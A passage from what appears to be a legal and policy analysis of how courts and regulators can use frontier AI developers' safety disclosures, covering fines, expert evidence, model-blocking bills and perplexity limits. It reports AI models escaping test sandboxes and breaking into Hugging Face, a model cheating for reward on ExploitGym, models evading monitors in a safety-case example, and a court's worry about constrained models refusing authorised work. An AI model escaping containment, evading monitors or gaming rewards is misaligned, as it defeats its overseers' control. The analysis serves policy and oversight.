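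$1 million / $50 billion = 0.002% of revenue,

or about ten and a half minutes of sales. The EU's maximum of 3% would be

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion,

or about 11 days of sales. (The EU uses the previous year's turnover, so a fast-growing company would pay less.)

A company that thinks only about money will also consider its chance of being caught. If that chance is one in ten, the expected fine in California is at most $100,000. Suppose the company has revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day. If a new model raises sales by 1%, releasing it a day early brings in about $1.4 million. On these figures, skipping a safety step that takes one day would be profitable even if the state were certain to impose the full $1 million fine.

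Penalties for repeated violations add up slowly. Ten violations would cost a developer at most $10 million in California and at most $28 million in Illinois, where the maximum is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other nine.

SB 53 does not specify how courts should count violations, which can greatly affect the total penalty. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under state consumer laws for deceptively marketing surgical mesh. The rate was only $1,250 per violation, but the courts counted more than 200,000 violations. If a court counted each day without a required document as a separate violation of SB 53, a year's delay could cost a developer $365 million. The more natural reading is one violation per document, so legislators who want a daily fine should write one into the law.

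Companies have other reasons to comply. A lawsuit can expose internal emails, and a finding that a company misled the public would help customers or shareholders who sue it later. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, a false statement about risk could cost it far more in investors' claims than in fines under SB 53. Some developers also want rules that bind their competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53.

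Even a small fine gives employees a stronger argument against skipping a test. Before 2026, an employee could object that it broke company policy, which an executive could change or waive. Now the employee can say that it is illegal, and the company's lawyers have to respond. This probably prevents careless omissions better than it prevents a deliberate lie about a model worth billions. To deter such lies, California would need a maximum fine that grows with revenue, as the EU's does.

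## How courts can use technical disclosures

Fines, private lawsuits and orders to withdraw a model require a court to make findings about a system that its own developer does not fully understand. Sceptics conclude that technical disclosures will help judges little.

### The sceptical argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A court can rely only on evidence that it understands.
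2. Nobody, including the developer, fully understands a frontier model.
3. A court therefore cannot rely on disclosures about one.

The second premise is largely true. Interpretability researchers try to trace how a model's artificial neurons produce its answers. Anthropic's team spent years working towards a complete account of these mechanisms, but Lindsey acknowledged in December that this has proven difficult (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, one obstacle was that different teams got different results when they mapped the concepts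 inside the same model.

Some researchers are more hopeful. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire reported that most neurons in large models have one main function. In a preliminary audit of the Chinese model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons did. Mowshowitz, reviewing the reactions in *I Can See Everything*, considers the finding important but overstated in places. Even if Cammarata is right, a court that knew what each neuron does would still not know why a model attacked a particular company.

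The first premise is much weaker, because courts can understand evidence about a machine without understanding the machine itself. Doctors still can't fully explain how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, yet courts regularly decide whether an anaesthetist gave too much. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that police may generally rely on a drug-sniffing dog for probable cause to search if the dog has done well in controlled tests and the defendant can challenge those tests. The Court didn't need to know how dogs detect drugs, though probable cause is a lower standard than proof at trial. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* makes a similar comparison with steam engines, which people used long before anyone understood the physics.

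The legal scholar Scott Brewer made a better version of the sceptics' case in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998). He argued that when experts disagree, a judge without scientific training often has no rational way to choose between them and falls back on their credentials or manner. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues found some evidence for this in a 2001 study that surveyed 400 state judges. Only about one in 20 clearly understood what an error rate is. But Brewer's objection matters only when a case depends on choosing between experts, and many cases about AI disclosures will not.

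### Five questions, from easiest to hardest

| Question | Interpretation needed | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer file the document on time? | Almost none | A dated receipt from the agency |
| Was it true when the developer made it? | Little | Test logs, network logs and a record of the model version |
| What did the developer know, and when? | Some | Alerts, internal messages and the names of people who read them |
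| Were its precautions reasonable? | A lot | The options it considered, with their costs and expected effects; other developers' practices |
| Did the model cause the harm? | Usually the most | The user's logs, the exact model version, and trials with and without the model |

A judge can answer the first question by checking dates. Answering the second usually requires comparing a statement with a record, such as network logs, which an engineer can explain in an hour.

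The third question concerns what people knew and decided, so the opacity of the model hardly matters. OpenAI's staff saw alerts on 27 June and 5 July, before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. A court could establish who read those alerts and what they decided, as it would in a case about a leaking pipeline.

Disclosures can also make it harder for a developer to claim that nobody could have foreseen what its model did. Yavar Bathaee, in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), warned that legal tests of intent and foreseeability break down when an AI acts in ways its makers did not expect. But a developer that has published a test in which its model escaped a sandbox would have difficulty arguing that a later escape was unforeseeable. Unfortunately, this also gives lawyers a reason to advise developers against running such tests.

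#### Reasonable precautions

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required when its burden is smaller than the loss it could prevent, multiplied by the probability of that loss. Suppose another week of checking a test environment costs $10 million and reduces the chance of a $2 billion break-in from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is

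(0.02 − 0.01) × $2 billion = $20 million,

so a developer that skipped the check was careless. But if the evidence supports any reduction between 0.2 and 3 percentage points, the saving could be anything from $4 million to $60 million, and the formula no longer gives a clear answer. The developer's own estimates from before the decision would be the most useful disclosure here, because it made them without knowing how things would turn out.

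Courts can compare a developer with its competitors, which is much easier when every large developer has to publish a safety framework. Following industry practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most of the industry didn't either.

Legislators can help courts by shifting the burden of proof. In 1838, when steamboat boilers often exploded for reasons that engineers disputed, Congress passed a law that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. A similar rule could apply to AI developers that fail to keep their test logs, since only they could have kept them.

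#### Causation

Consider the hypothetical trial in which 18 of 30 novices completed a laboratory task with a model's help and 6 of 30 did so without it. If the model never made anyone fail, the share of successful users who needed it is

(0.60 − 0.20) / 0.60 ≈ 67%.

An American civil court usually asks whether something was more likely than not, so 67% would be enough if the person in the case resembled those novices. The Ninth Circuit used this reasoning in 1995 when it required evidence that a drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. But the novice study had only 60 participants, so its 95% interval runs from about 28% to 85%. A developer's lawyer would point out that the lower figure is below 50%, and the other side would need a larger study to rebut that well.

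After a model has acted on its own, the developer can run it again with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a human defendant. The UK AI Security Institute did this when it replayed its July test. A replay requires the exact version of the model, its instructions and its tools, but SB 53 does not require developers to keep any of these.

Evidence from a model's internal activity may also help courts. Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and researchers now have tools that translate some of its internal activity into text. Anthropic's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. A court should treat the tools' output as a lead to check against logs and replays.

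### One capability test under Rule 702

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony in US federal courts to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and apply those methods properly to the case (LexBlog, 2026). The party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets each requirement.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed several factors for judging whether expert testimony is reliable. They include whether anyone can test the expert's method, whether other experts have reviewed it, whether the field generally accepts it, and what its error rate is. In 1999 the Court extended this scrutiny to engineers and other technical experts and said that judges may apply the factors flexibly.

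If the victims of a biological attack sued a developer, their expert might rely on a virology test score. Anthropic, for example, reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test where human experts averaged 0.221. The test appears to be the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025 with the same expert average.

**Testability.** Another expert can check whether the score is near 0.58 by running the same questions on the same model. The expert needs the exact model snapshot and the questions, not all of which are public. The developer has both or can get them, and a court can require it to share them under a confidentiality order.

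**Error rate.** If the developer used all 322 questions, the sampling error is

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 322) ≈ 0.05,

which leaves the model far above the human experts. But the victims care about a different error, namely how often a model with a high score would turn out to be little help to a real attacker. Estimating it would take laboratory trials on several models, and such trials are slow and rare.

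**Peer review.** Virologists and AI researchers have been able to criticise the test's design since 2025. A developer's own run of the test gets comparable review only if the developer discloses enough detail, such as the elicitation method, for others to find mistakes.

Several developers report scores on the test, so an expert could fairly say that the field generally accepts it as a measure of virology knowledge. The field has not agreed on what score would indicate that a model is dangerous.

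A judge should probably admit the score as evidence that the model contained a great deal of practical knowledge about virology and that the developer was aware of this, but it would be much weaker evidence that the model made this attack possible. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court let judges exclude an expert opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data, and there could easily be such a gap between a written test and a working weapon. *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence* (2021), by Paul Grimm (then a federal judge), Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, makes the related point that a system can be reliable, in that it gives consistent results, without being a valid measure of what the court wants to know.

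Cases under SB 53 and similar laws would usually go to state courts, which have their own rules on expert evidence. California, New York and Illinois still require new scientific techniques to be generally accepted in their field, while a federal judge could weigh general acceptance against other factors. Standards for reporting test results would help both developers and their opponents meet the state requirement.

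### Proposed Rule 707

A party may offer a machine's output as evidence without an expert. For example, a lawyer might present a chart showing that a model misbehaved in 3% of conversations, based on another AI's grading of those conversations. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's conditions to such output if a human witness giving the same opinion would have to meet them. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* quotes wording that exempts "basic scientific instruments", which would include thermometers.

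The rule is on hold. Proskauer reports that the federal courts' Standing Committee approved it for public comment in June 2025 and sent it back for revision and further study a year later. In between, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. LexVisio (2026) reports that the Advisory Committee then scheduled a meeting with technical experts for 15 October 2026.

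Many of the objections were about scope. The Washington Legal Foundation pointed out that a computer printout is literally "machine-generated evidence". That is a fair criticism of the drafting, but the gap is real and will matter more as AI developers increasingly use models to grade and monitor other models. Until the committee closes it, lawyers can object under Rule 901, which lets a party authenticate a machine's output by showing that the process "produces an accurate result". The Texas Law Review essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a committee memo that criticised this provision for mixing up authenticity with reliability.

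When a result depends on a grading model, a judge can ask how often that model agrees with human graders without waiting for a new rule. Developers should disclose that figure with every such result.

### Neutral experts and trade secrets

Federal judges can appoint their own expert under Rule 706. Both sides receive the expert's findings and may cross-examine the expert, and in most civil cases they share the cost. This partly answers Brewer's objection, because the judge can consult an expert whom neither side hired. In 1996, facing thousands of claims that silicone breast implants caused disease, Judge Sam Pointer appointed a panel of four scientists. They reported in 1998 that the evidence did not support a link to the main diseases in dispute. Two years would be too slow for a dispute about a model that its developer will replace in months.

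Judges have seldom used their power to appoint experts. A 1993 survey by the Federal Judicial Center found that only about a fifth of federal trial judges had ever done so. In AI cases, judges may also struggle to find an expert who has never worked for a large developer or accepted funding from one.

A judge can also appoint a special master, who manages part of a case and recommends findings. A master with technical training could decide which logs a developer must hand over, or supervise a replay of an incident on the developer's computers. The two sides could then argue about the results without months of dispute over access. Courts have also used technical monitors after judgment. A 2002 order in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft created a three-person technical committee with access to the company's source code.

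European courts have addressed what counts as an explanation, a question American judges will also face. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

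A developer could give that kind of explanation for a frontier model without understanding its neurons, by changing one input at a time and reporting how the output changes. It would need to repeat each test, because the model may answer the same question differently each time. The explanation would be incomplete, because it would show which inputs matter but not why.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court said that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot automatically put trade secrets first. The ruling concerns the data protection rights of people affected by automated decisions, so it does not entitle anyone to a frontier developer's safety tests. Its procedure for trade secrets would still work well in such cases, because the developer could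 not decide for itself what to withhold from a judge.

American courts already do something similar with confidentiality orders. In 2024, OpenAI agreed in a copyright case to let lawyers for the authors suing it inspect training data on a secured computer with no internet connection.

### Hired experts, careful documents and deference

Each side in an American lawsuit normally hires its own experts and picks people who agree with it. To address this problem, Edward Cheng's *The Consensus Rule* (2022) argues that courts should ask what the relevant community of experts believes instead of judging the science themselves. This works well for vaccines, but it will often fail for frontier models because the experts have not reached a consensus. A judge can at least make both sides' experts answer the same written questions, including what result would change their minds.

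Developers will also write documents with a future lawsuit in mind. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway tried to use its train driver's statement about a crash as evidence. The Supreme Court refused to treat the statement as an ordinary business record because the railway had taken it mainly for use in litigation. A developer that offers its own polished incident report may face the same objection. Automatically generated logs should be easier to admit and more believable.

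Lawyers may also advise companies to write nothing. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a court ordered the bank to hand over a forensic report it had commissioned through its lawyers. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who respond to such breaches and found that lawyers often told investigators not to produce a written report. The EU's code of practice helps prevent this by requiring companies to write a root-cause analysis after a serious incident.

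#### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Courts may also accept a technical claim because of who makes it. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in a 2-1 decision.

The appeals court majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to the AP report in myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and said the department "reasonably feared" that the company might alter the model to prevent it from doing authorised work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of a "deeply sobering prospect"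 that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic's admission proves that Claude refuses some tasks, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely the model is to fail in the middle of an operation. Testers could study that by running the version supplied to the military through several thousand realistic tasks and counting the failures. But the majority only had to decide whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, so the government could win without such a test. The same court had already expressed reluctance to manage how the department obtains AI during a conflict when it refused to suspend the designation in April, according to MeriTalk.

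Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco deferred much less to the government over a parallel designation under a different law. Earlier in her case, the government's lawyer admitted that he knew of no evidence contradicting Anthropic's account of whether it could shut down the model, Mondaq reports. In August, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim". Lin found that officials had acted to punish Anthropic, without "any articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model", according to Formosa Deportiva's copy of an ABC News report.

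The two decisions do not formally conflict. The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and said the law before it did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's part. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Courts commonly defer to the military, which is often sensible because judges know little about running a war. Deference is riskier when an official makes a claim about software, because the agency may know less about it than the developer does. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring an agency to put its technical finding in writing, along with the tests behind it, before a court gives the finding any weight. The same rule should apply to a developer that asks a court to trust its experts' judgment.

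### Asking a judge to block a model

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could halt a model's release or use only if the Commerce Department obtained an order from a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds for death, injury and damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

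The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that these rules make it very hard to block a dangerous model. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking it. A judge is unlikely to ignore the danger at issue in the case, but a list that mentions only the harms of blocking would help the developer's lawyers.

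Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft as a balance. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the conditions for using it must not be so strict that officials never do. Mowshowitz quotes this in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that officials should be able to stop a model first and argue later, because some catastrophes cannot be undone. Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the US government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

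The July version of the FRONTIER Act takes Mowshowitz's approach. Commerce could issue an emergency order immediately, and the developer could then request a fast hearing where the department would have to justify the order, as Rep. Trahan's office explains. The developer could then go to federal court. A provisional order would lapse after about 45 days, according to PolicyRisk. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also discussing a government power to block models in September, subject to challenge in federal court, but had published no text.

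Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has since gone further than the company's draft. On 30 November he proposed that regulators should be able to block releases, training and internal use when the risk is unacceptable, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

#### How sure the judge should be

Suppose a model earns $50 million a day, and blocking it for 45 days costs $2.25 billion. If it might cause a catastrophe costing $100 billion, and the block would prevent it, the expected costs are equal when the probability is

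$2.25 billion / $100 billion = 2.25%.

A judge who required the catastrophe to be more likely than not would refuse to block a model with a 40% chance of causing it. That would save $2.25 billion but accept an expected loss of $40 billion. The statute should make clear that Commerce has to prove only a risk of catastrophe, and specify roughly how large that risk must be. Anthropic's draft sets the size of the harm, but none of the summaries mentions a minimum probability.

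Courts have acted on uncertain evidence of harm before. In the 1970s the Reserve Mining Company was dumping waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth. Nobody could say how many people would fall ill, if any. The trial judge, assisted by a court-appointed medical expert, closed the plant in April 1974. An appeals court suspended the order two days later. In 1975 it ruled that the fibres were a reasonable cause for medical concern and gave the company time to switch to dumping on land. The appeals court could act without proof that the fibres had killed anyone because it matched the remedy to the uncertainty. However, a gradual remedy is better suited to slow pollution than to an AI model that could cause harm within days.

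The FRONTIER Act has the better order of events because people could die during a slow court case if officials are right about the danger, whereas a mistaken short emergency order costs the developer some revenue. Anthropic's draft guards better against abuse because a judge would examine the evidence afresh. Congress could combine them by letting Commerce block a model for two weeks and requiring a judge, advised by a neutral expert, to approve anything longer.

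#### What the record would have to contain

To approve a longer block, the judge would need:

1. the exact version of the model, its safeguards, and who is using it now, including the developer's own staff
2. the tests that suggest a danger, with their elicitation methods, number of trials, uncertainty and human baselines
3. the results of attempts to get around the safeguards, including how long they took
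4. the steps from the model's ability to the predicted harm, and what else an attacker would need
5. a range for the probability of that harm, with the reasoning behind it
6. whether other available models, especially ones that anyone can download, have the same ability
7. less drastic measures, such as limiting access to vetted users, and why they would fail
8. the cost of a block to the developer and its users, and the cost of doing nothing
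9. assessments that disagree with the government's, and any gaps in the access that its experts had
10. the result that would justify lifting the block

The sixth item could determine the outcome of many cases. If a downloadable model can already do the same thing, a block would hurt the developer's customers but hardly slow an attacker.

The second and third items would often come from evaluators paid by the developer. Under Anthropic's draft, those evaluators could certify themselves, so the judge might first have to hold a hearing on their competence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls a licence for evaluators the bare minimum.

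Commerce could not assemble all of this from scratch in two weeks. It would have to take most of the first three items from documents the developer had already filed, and SB 53's summaries lack the necessary detail.

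## How legislators and agencies can use technical disclosures

Most filings will never reach a court, where each side usually hires an expert to explain technical documents and challenge the other side's reading. Officials who receive filings have no such help, so the value of a filing depends mainly on how well their office can interpret it.

### From a filing to a decision

A filing has to pass through five steps. First, an official logs it and checks that it is complete. Someone then decides how urgent it is. Next, an expert reads it and questions the developer. The expert then writes a summary for a person who could not follow the original. Finally, that person decides what to do, such as warning other companies, opening an investigation or asking for a change in the law.

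It is easy to write a summary that is too technical for officials to use. In the hypothetical trial where novices attempted a laboratory task with and without a model's help, an expert might report "uplift of 40 percentage points (95% interval 17 to 63)". A governor could do more with this summary: "The model makes untrained people much better at a task related to biological weapons. The trial was small, but even the lowest plausible figure is serious. The company plans to release the model on 1 March, and the health department should see the results before then."

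California has built the first step, a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, which is linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The later steps depend on a very small staff. The governor's budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES's work under SB 53, out of 1,914 positions at the agency, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). It proposed eight positions and $2.2 million for the state's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53.

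Two people can probably handle the routine filings. If eight large developers each sent a summary every quarter, Cal OES would receive 32 a year, fewer than three a month. But it's hard to find two people who understand cyberattacks, virology and the ways a model might deceive its developer, and a serious incident could keep both busy for weeks. The agency also has to compete with developers for staff. Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, now works at Cal OES, but Ziosi and colleagues also list one contributor who has gone to Anthropic and another to OpenAI.

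The tasks of New York's office include administering the law and approving federal rules as substitutes for the state's incident reporting, according to Davis Polk. Government Technology reports that the office must also assess large developers and publish a report every year. Because it can charge developers for its costs, it may be able to hire more people than Cal OES without a dispute over the state budget.

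The EU AI Office has the strongest powers but is short of staff. Christoph describes the unit for systemic-risk models as small, and the pool of outsiders qualified to evaluate such models as even smaller. The Office can draw on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, whose formal alert about a model can start an evaluation. This is a useful safeguard against slow triage because someone outside the Office can make it prioritize a filing.

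The national testing institutes have more of the expertise needed to assess technical disclosures. Britain gave the forerunner of its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023, and the institute now has more than 100 technical staff. In 2024 the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's forerunner. Neither institute receives SB 53 filings automatically, though Cal OES may send incident reports to the federal government.

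#### What Congress gave up in 1995

From 1972, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied and explained technical questions for congressional committees. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. OTA had about 140 permanent staff and a yearly budget of about $22 million when a new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995.

Several bodies now give Congress technical advice. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) began trial technology assessments in 2002 and created a science and technology team in 2019. Outside fellowships also place engineers and scientists in congressional offices for about a year. The GAO's assessments are careful, but one can take a year or more, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time. Congress never repealed the law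 that established the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could revive the office by funding it.

### California's first annual report

Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a list of agency reports, gives the first due date as 1 January 2027 and shows nothing filed yet. The information in the report must be anonymised and aggregated. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also bars the report from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

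Anonymity is very hard to achieve with so few companies. If two developers each report one incident and Cal OES publishes their combined cost as $30 million, either developer can subtract its own loss to learn its rival's. For this reason, statistical agencies commonly withhold any total with fewer than three contributors. A description reveals even more, since anyone who read the news last summer could name the company whose model "broke into a model-sharing platform during a test".

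Small counts are also easy to over-read. If Cal OES counts two incidents in 2026 and six in 2027, somebody will announce that AI incidents have tripled. But if the true rate had not changed, the chance of eight incidents splitting at least that unevenly between the two years would be

2 × (28 + 8 + 1) / 2⁸ ≈ 29%.

A report of zero incidents in a year proves little about the underlying rate, which could still be about three a year. If incidents happen independently at that average rate, the chance of a year with none is e^(−3), or about 5%.

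The first Cal OES report could well be empty or nearly empty, because the agency decided that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify. But the governor's November announcement, carried in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments. A legislator who saw only the Cal OES report might conclude that there were few incidents in 2026.

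Cal OES could avoid this by reporting on the process as well as the incidents, including how many reports arrived, how many it judged not to qualify and why, how long developers took to file, and how often an outsider noticed the problem first. Most of those figures reveal little about any one company, though the agency would have to watch for counts small enough to identify one. A separate chapter could name companies that have already made incidents public and discuss those incidents using only the companies' public accounts.

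Legislators who want more detail can ask Cal OES for the individual reports, but it does not have to send them, and the copies it sends may be redacted to protect trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The California Department of Technology must also recommend updates to SB 53 to legislators each year (California Governor's Office, 2025). Its advice would be better if Cal OES shared the incident reports with it, which the statute allows.

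### Four ways to make a disclosure usable

Officials can set **thresholds with a fixed response**, so that a certain result triggers an action decided in advance. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend this for dangers that are widespread and hard to reverse, and they also recommend having ways to roll back a model or shut it down. With a threshold in place, officials only have to check whether a result crossed it, which is especially important in an emergency.

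Results near a threshold are hard to act on, but a rule with two levels would help. One estimate put the speedup in Anthropic's AI research at 1.88 times, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, against a threshold of 2. A rule could give an outside evaluator access when the top of the interval passes 2, and require the company to stop using the model to build its successors when the bottom does. Under that rule, this estimate would have brought in the evaluator without stopping the work. The rule would also give companies a reason to measure carefully, since a sloppy measurement widens the interval and triggers the review sooner. It would not help with dangers that its drafters did not foresee.

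Engineers call a structured safety argument a **safety case**. Britain began requiring one for each offshore oil installation after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator states a claim, breaks it into steps and attaches evidence to each, so a critic can challenge one step without redoing the whole analysis.

Suppose a developer argues that its model would cause a catastrophe only if it had the ability (50%), tried to (1%) and got past the monitoring (10%). Multiplying these gives

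0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.05%.

A legislator with no technical training can see that the estimate depends mostly on the 1% and ask where that figure came from. If a reviewer thinks the monitoring would miss half of all attempts, the risk rises to 0.25%. A good reviewer would also object that the steps are related, because a model capable of causing a catastrophe is probably better than most at evading monitors. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in this way, accepting the conclusion but putting more weight on the models' limited abilities than on the safeguards.

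Safety cases can become paperwork that documents an assumption of safety instead of testing it. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and 14 people died, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found the aircraft's safety case full of errors. The people preparing it had assumed that a plane with a long record of flying was safe, and set out to document that. An AI company that has already announced a release date would be under similar pressure to conclude that its model is safe.

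A trusted independent body could interpret safety filings for legislators, much as the Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost of bills for members of Congress, few of whom could reproduce its estimates. Most people with the skill to interpret these filings work for AI companies or for evaluators that depend on those companies for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The governor's expert advisers suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. Legislators also need to know what to ask evaluators for. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that in October they were still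 learning what evaluators do.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of AI ability that can be tracked over time. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before, with the change coming around April 2024. Anyone can see that change on a chart. But a health official cannot tell from the index whether models improved at writing software or at planning virology experiments.

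| Method | What a non-specialist has to judge | Main weakness | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold with a fixed response | Whether a result crossed the line | Unforeseen dangers; results near the line | Emergencies |
| Safety argument | Which step looks weakest | The writer may assume the conclusion | Large decisions, such as a release |
| Independent interpreter | Whom to trust | Too few experts, who often depend on developers | Unusual or disputed filings |
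| Single number | Whether the trend has changed | Hides which abilities improved | Early warning |

An office with two employees should probably start by checking results against thresholds, and borrow specialists from a national institute to interpret any result that crosses one. Reading a safety case properly takes more specialists than Cal OES has.

### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI has proposed giving one measurement, perplexity, much more weight. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal for the company eight days later. Anews'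 *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They called perplexity the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, one token at a time. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N tokens that actually came next,

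perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 has a perplexity of 64^(1/4) ≈ 2.8. This is about the uncertainty of choosing among 2.8 equally likely options at each step. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

The measure is useful because it changes fairly smoothly as models improve, and models can't reach a top score on it as they can on exams. METR used OpenAI's published record to calculate, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), that loss (the logarithm of perplexity) had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Outsiders could hardly have learned this from a system card.

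Comparing companies is harder, as Pachocki acknowledges. Suppose two models both give a sentence an overall probability of 1/64, but one splits it into four tokens and the other into three. Their perplexities are 64^(1/4) ≈ 2.8 and 64^(1/3) = 4, although they predicted the sentence equally well. Calculating perplexity per character instead of per token fixes that. The choice of text is a bigger problem. OpenAI took its figures from its own internal code, so nobody outside can verify them, and if it published the code, other developers would soon train their models on it and those models would score too well. A government institute could avoid this by testing every company's model on a text it keeps secret.

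Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

A developer close to a perplexity limit could game it by lowering the probabilities its model gives to its top predictions. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9, its perplexity on that token is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1. If the developer flattens the probabilities so that the correct token gets 0.6, perplexity rises to about 1.7, but the model still ranks the same token first. A tester with full access could detect and reverse this, but an official who sees only the reported figure could not.

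The point about reinforcement learning is more serious. Perplexity mostly reflects pretraining, and Pachocki accepts that it does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company that reached the limit could then keep making its model more capable without changing its perplexity. Reinforcement learning might also be the more dangerous way to improve a model, since a model rewarded for results can learn to cheat to get them, as OpenAI's did on ExploitGym.

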